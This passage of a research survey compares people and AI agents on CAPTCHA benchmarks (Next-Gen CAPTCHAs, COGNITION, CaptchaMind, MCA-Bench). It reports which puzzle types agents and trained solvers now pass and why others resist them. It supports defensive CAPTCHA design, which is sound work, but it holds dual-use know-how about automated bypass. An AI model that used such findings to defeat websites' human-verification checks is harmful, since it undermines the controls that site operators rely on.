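None of these results is for a new type of puzzle. Wang and colleagues claim strong performance on unseen tasks and mention a version trained without one of the eight types, but they give no result for that version.

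### Twenty-seven new families

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents new types of puzzle designed to stop agents, which are solvers that view a web page and control the mouse and keyboard. Leading models had become good at some older puzzles. The best agents succeeded on 80–90% of first attempts at Bingo, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row. Some reached 100% on a puzzle that asks the visitor to select an animal.

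Liu and colleagues think that agents find these puzzles easy because the puzzles break down into short steps. An agent reads the grid, tries each possible swap and clicks the right cells. They therefore looked for tasks that people do by eye but that are hard to break down this way. The 27 families of tasks include folding a flat pattern into a cube, finding the rearmost of several overlapping shapes, and reading text that is visible only because its dots move differently from the background.

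A program generates both the puzzle and its answer for 25 of the 27 families. For the rolling die, for example, it can choose a starting position and a path, calculate which face ends up on top, and draw the scene. It can make as many puzzles as the website needs. People prepared the puzzles for the other two families, which involve mirrors and shadows.

Liu and colleagues then made 20 trial puzzles for each candidate family and kept the family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of them and people solved more than 90% of a sample of ten. They drew 519 puzzles from the remaining families and tested the slowest models on a subset of 135.

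| Solver | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| People with a computing background | 268 | 98.8% |
| People without one | 216 | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 1.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 519 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 0.9% |

GPT-5.2 solved only eight puzzles in 135 attempts (5.9%), so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the gap between models and people is clear. Those attempts cost $3,122, or about $390 for each puzzle solved. The first group of people took 31 seconds on average, although a puzzle that requires matching views of a wire frame took them two minutes.

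The 98.8% is probably too high for the general public. The eight people in the second group failed about one puzzle in seven, and one person aged over 80 solved 66.7%. A group of eight is too small for a precise estimate, but its average was below the 90% that each family had to reach in the filter.

These results also predate the current models. In the *AdaLoop* tests, GPT-6 Astra solved over 70% of the out-of-distribution puzzles. Those puzzles are not CAPTCHAs, but the high score suggests that newer agents may no longer score in single digits on the 27 families.

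### How the filter and the browser affect the gap

The filter partly determines Gemini 3 Flash's low score, just as ImageNet-A's filter did for the ResNet-50s used to build it. The other models' scores are better evidence that the puzzles are hard, because Liu and colleagues did not use those models to choose the families. Liu and colleagues do not report how many candidates they rejected. The 27 families they kept could have come from 30 candidates, which would mean that almost any new idea stops these agents, or from 300, which would mean that a designer has to try many ideas to find one that works.

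The fall from 80–90% on Bingo to single digits on the new families also overstates the effect of novelty, because Liu and colleagues chose Bingo as an example of a puzzle agents had already beaten and selected the new families for being difficult. Some older puzzles are still hard for models too.

The software that connects the model to the browser matters as well. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 135-puzzle subset with three different agent programs:

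| Agent program | Solved | Number of puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 0.0% | 0 |
| Browser-Use | 1.48% | 2 |
| Claude Cowork | 4.44% | 6 |

In the main test, the same model with Browser-Use solved four puzzles, so a difference of two or three puzzles may be due to chance or a change of settings. The agent performed far worse than people with all three programs.

A bigger problem is that ten of the 27 families use moving pictures, which people watched as animations, while Browser-Use gives the model only a screenshot at each step. In several of these families, the shape or text appears only through motion, so a single screenshot shows only noise. These families are a real obstacle for that agent, but a low score on them does not show that the model would fail if it received a video.

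New puzzles may also become easier once a solver has some advice. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a short hint for each family, written by Gemini 3 Pro with access to the puzzle's code. The average success rate rose from 3.2% to 6.4%. Almost all of the gain came from one family, in which the visitor has to click on red dots as they appear. The success rate on that family rose from 15% to 100%, while the rates on most others changed little and a few fell. The hints were better informed than an outsider's would be. They were enough to teach the agent the red-dot task, but they did not help it see or count better.

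### Failures to see and failures to click

An agent can fail a puzzle because it misreads the picture or because it cannot carry out the right action. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to interaction. In one jigsaw, the agent looked at the right area but pressed "Submit" at the sixth step without ever dragging a piece. More time to reason would not have helped unless the agent realised it had to drag.

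The scores for single families give a more mixed picture. People solved every puzzle they tried from the families in this table:

| Task | How to answer | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Count the holes in shapes | Type a number | 0% |
| Roll a die along a path | Type a number | 15% |
| Match a flat pattern to a folded cube | Select a picture | 20% |
| Click on red dots as they appear | Click at the right moment | 20% |
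| Put together an ordinary jigsaw | Drag the pieces | 60% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60% on five jigsaws and the other models solved none, so at least one agent could drag pieces. Every model failed every time at counting holes, where the answer is just a typed number, so clumsy mouse control probably doesn't explain those failures.

Testing a model without a browser removes some of this uncertainty. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*COGNITION*, 2025) sent the puzzle's picture and instructions directly to the model and asked for the answer as text. On a similar hole-counting task, seven model set-ups failed all 140 attempts. On a puzzle with several groups of dice, GPT-5 answered 92 instead of 69. It had added its group totals correctly, so it must have misread or miscounted the dice.

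Failures on puzzles that require a click are harder to interpret, even without a browser. GPT-5 sometimes listed icons in the right order but gave coordinates 40 to 300 pixels away from them. In another puzzle, where it had to mark the end of a car's route, it described a sensible way to trace the route but chose a point more than 700 pixels from the end. *COGNITION* treats both as failures to turn correct reasoning into coordinates. That is plausible for the icons, but an error of 700 pixels could also mean that the model never found the end of the route, because a model's description of its method is weak evidence of what it recognized in the image.

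How a solver has to answer can greatly affect its score. Both *COGNITION* and *CaptchaMind* include click-order puzzles from Open CaptchaWorld. In *COGNITION*, the models averaged below 20%. In *CaptchaMind*, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 15 out of 20 and another commercial model, Qwen-VL-Max, solved 17. *COGNITION* required the whole sequence of coordinates in one reply, while *CaptchaMind* let the solver click one icon at a time and gave feedback after each click. The models were different, and the tolerance for near misses may have been too, but the feedback probably explains much of the gap.

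A developer could separate the two kinds of failure with two simpler tests. In the first, the model would name or describe the target. In the second, the developer would give the model the target's location and have it click or drag.

### Which types hold up

*COGNITION* tests models on 18 puzzle types, using 378 examples from Open CaptchaWorld. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. On average, they solved 42.3% with the website's own instructions and 43.4% with clearer ones, so unclear wording was not the main difficulty.

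Eleven CAPTCHA types had average success rates above 40%. They include selecting an animal, recognising objects in a grid, matching images, and Bingo. The researchers call these types broken because a solver can often try again. If attempts are independent, a solver with a 40% success rate has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a solver with a 20% rate has a 49% chance.

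Six types stayed below a 20% success rate: adding up dice, placing a dot at the end of a path, picking the largest area, clicking icons in order, selecting the parts of a picture that contain an object, and matching an object's rotation. They mostly require counting or precise positions. Giving GPT-5 two solved examples raised its success rate on rotation from 0% to 50%, which suggests that part of the difficulty was understanding the task. The examples did not help with dice, and they reduced the success rate for selecting parts of a picture from 30% to 0%. In four of those failures, GPT-5 described the example picture instead of the one it was meant to examine.

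These six types are hard for general models without special training, but a trained solver may do much better. The full *CaptchaMind* method solved 86.0% of its own rotation puzzles, 87.5% of its puzzles that involve clicking icons in order, and 72.5% of its dice puzzles. Its dice puzzles also seem to have been easier than those in *COGNITION*, since GPT-5 solved 42% of them but none of the *COGNITION* ones. A puzzle's type is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, which depends on the number of objects, the clutter and the accuracy the website requires.

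Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *MCA-Bench* to find which CAPTCHA types stay hard for a solver trained on them. They trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for each of 20 types and tested it on new puzzles of the same type. The table shows some of the types on which the trained solvers did best and worst.

| Puzzle | Trained solver | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hollow shape | 99.5% | 98.5% |
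| Read a distorted word | 98.5% | 84.0% |
| Select pictures in a 3 × 3 grid | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Slide a block into place | 36.0% | 74.0% |
| Read separate distorted characters | 32.0% | 92.0% |
| Rotate a block into place | 28.0% | 76.0% |
| Select the answer to a sum | 2.5% | 78.0% |
| Swap pieces of a 3 × 3 jigsaw | 1.5% | 80.5% |

The trained solver beat people on seven of the 20 types, so those puzzles block people more often than they block solvers of this kind. On others, thousands of training examples barely helped. The solver scored 98.5% on sums given as text but 2.5% when it had to select the answer in a picture, so poor arithmetic is probably not the cause of the low score.

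Some of the low scores may be due to how the solver was tested. Wu and colleagues shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which could hide small details. Their solver reached 36.0% on sliding puzzles, while the solver in *CaptchaMind*, built from the same model, reached 91.5%. *MCA-Bench* also scores whether the movement looks human, while *CaptchaMind* checks only where the piece ends up, so neither result applies to sliding puzzles in general.

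Designers can make an easy puzzle harder by asking for more precision. *COGNITION* modified a puzzle in which visitors select an animal, so that they had to click within 15 pixels of each of the animal's visible eyes. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to 0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from over 90% to 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3% and Qwen3-VL 20.0%. Some models clicked where a second eye would be on an animal seen from the side. Others clicked on the face but missed the eye. The researchers argue that pointing at eyes comes naturally to people, but a tolerance of 15 pixels could cause trouble on a small touchscreen or for someone with unsteady hands. A website would need to measure how many visitors fail before using this puzzle.

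### Who invents the puzzles

In nearly all of these experiments, people invented the puzzle types and ordinary programs made most of the individual puzzles. These setups differ from testers that learn from a recogniser's mistakes. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to reject puzzle families that were too easy, but it did not suggest replacements, and the programs did not adapt to the agents' answers.

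A learned model played a larger part in *MCA-Bench*, where a Qwen language model wrote arithmetic and common-sense questions and people removed the unsuitable ones. The trained solver correctly answered 98.5% of the arithmetic questions and 97.0% of the common-sense questions, while people scored 97.0% and 86.0%. These puzzles were among the easiest for the solver, so they were not hard for a model just because another model wrote them. But nobody had trained the question-writing model to find failures, and it wrote only the two types of question that people had chosen.

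IllusionCAPTCHA, a 2025 design, uses visual illusions that people can see through. According to *COGNITION*, vision-language models scored close to random guessing on it. Here too, researchers chose the type of puzzle.

A tester that invented new types of CAPTCHA would need to find questions that a solver gets wrong, write clear instructions, work out the right answers and check that people could solve the puzzles quickly. The last check is slow because each type needs new volunteers, while a solver may need only more examples. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) simulated a year of changing puzzles and found that a solver that kept learning recovered after each change.
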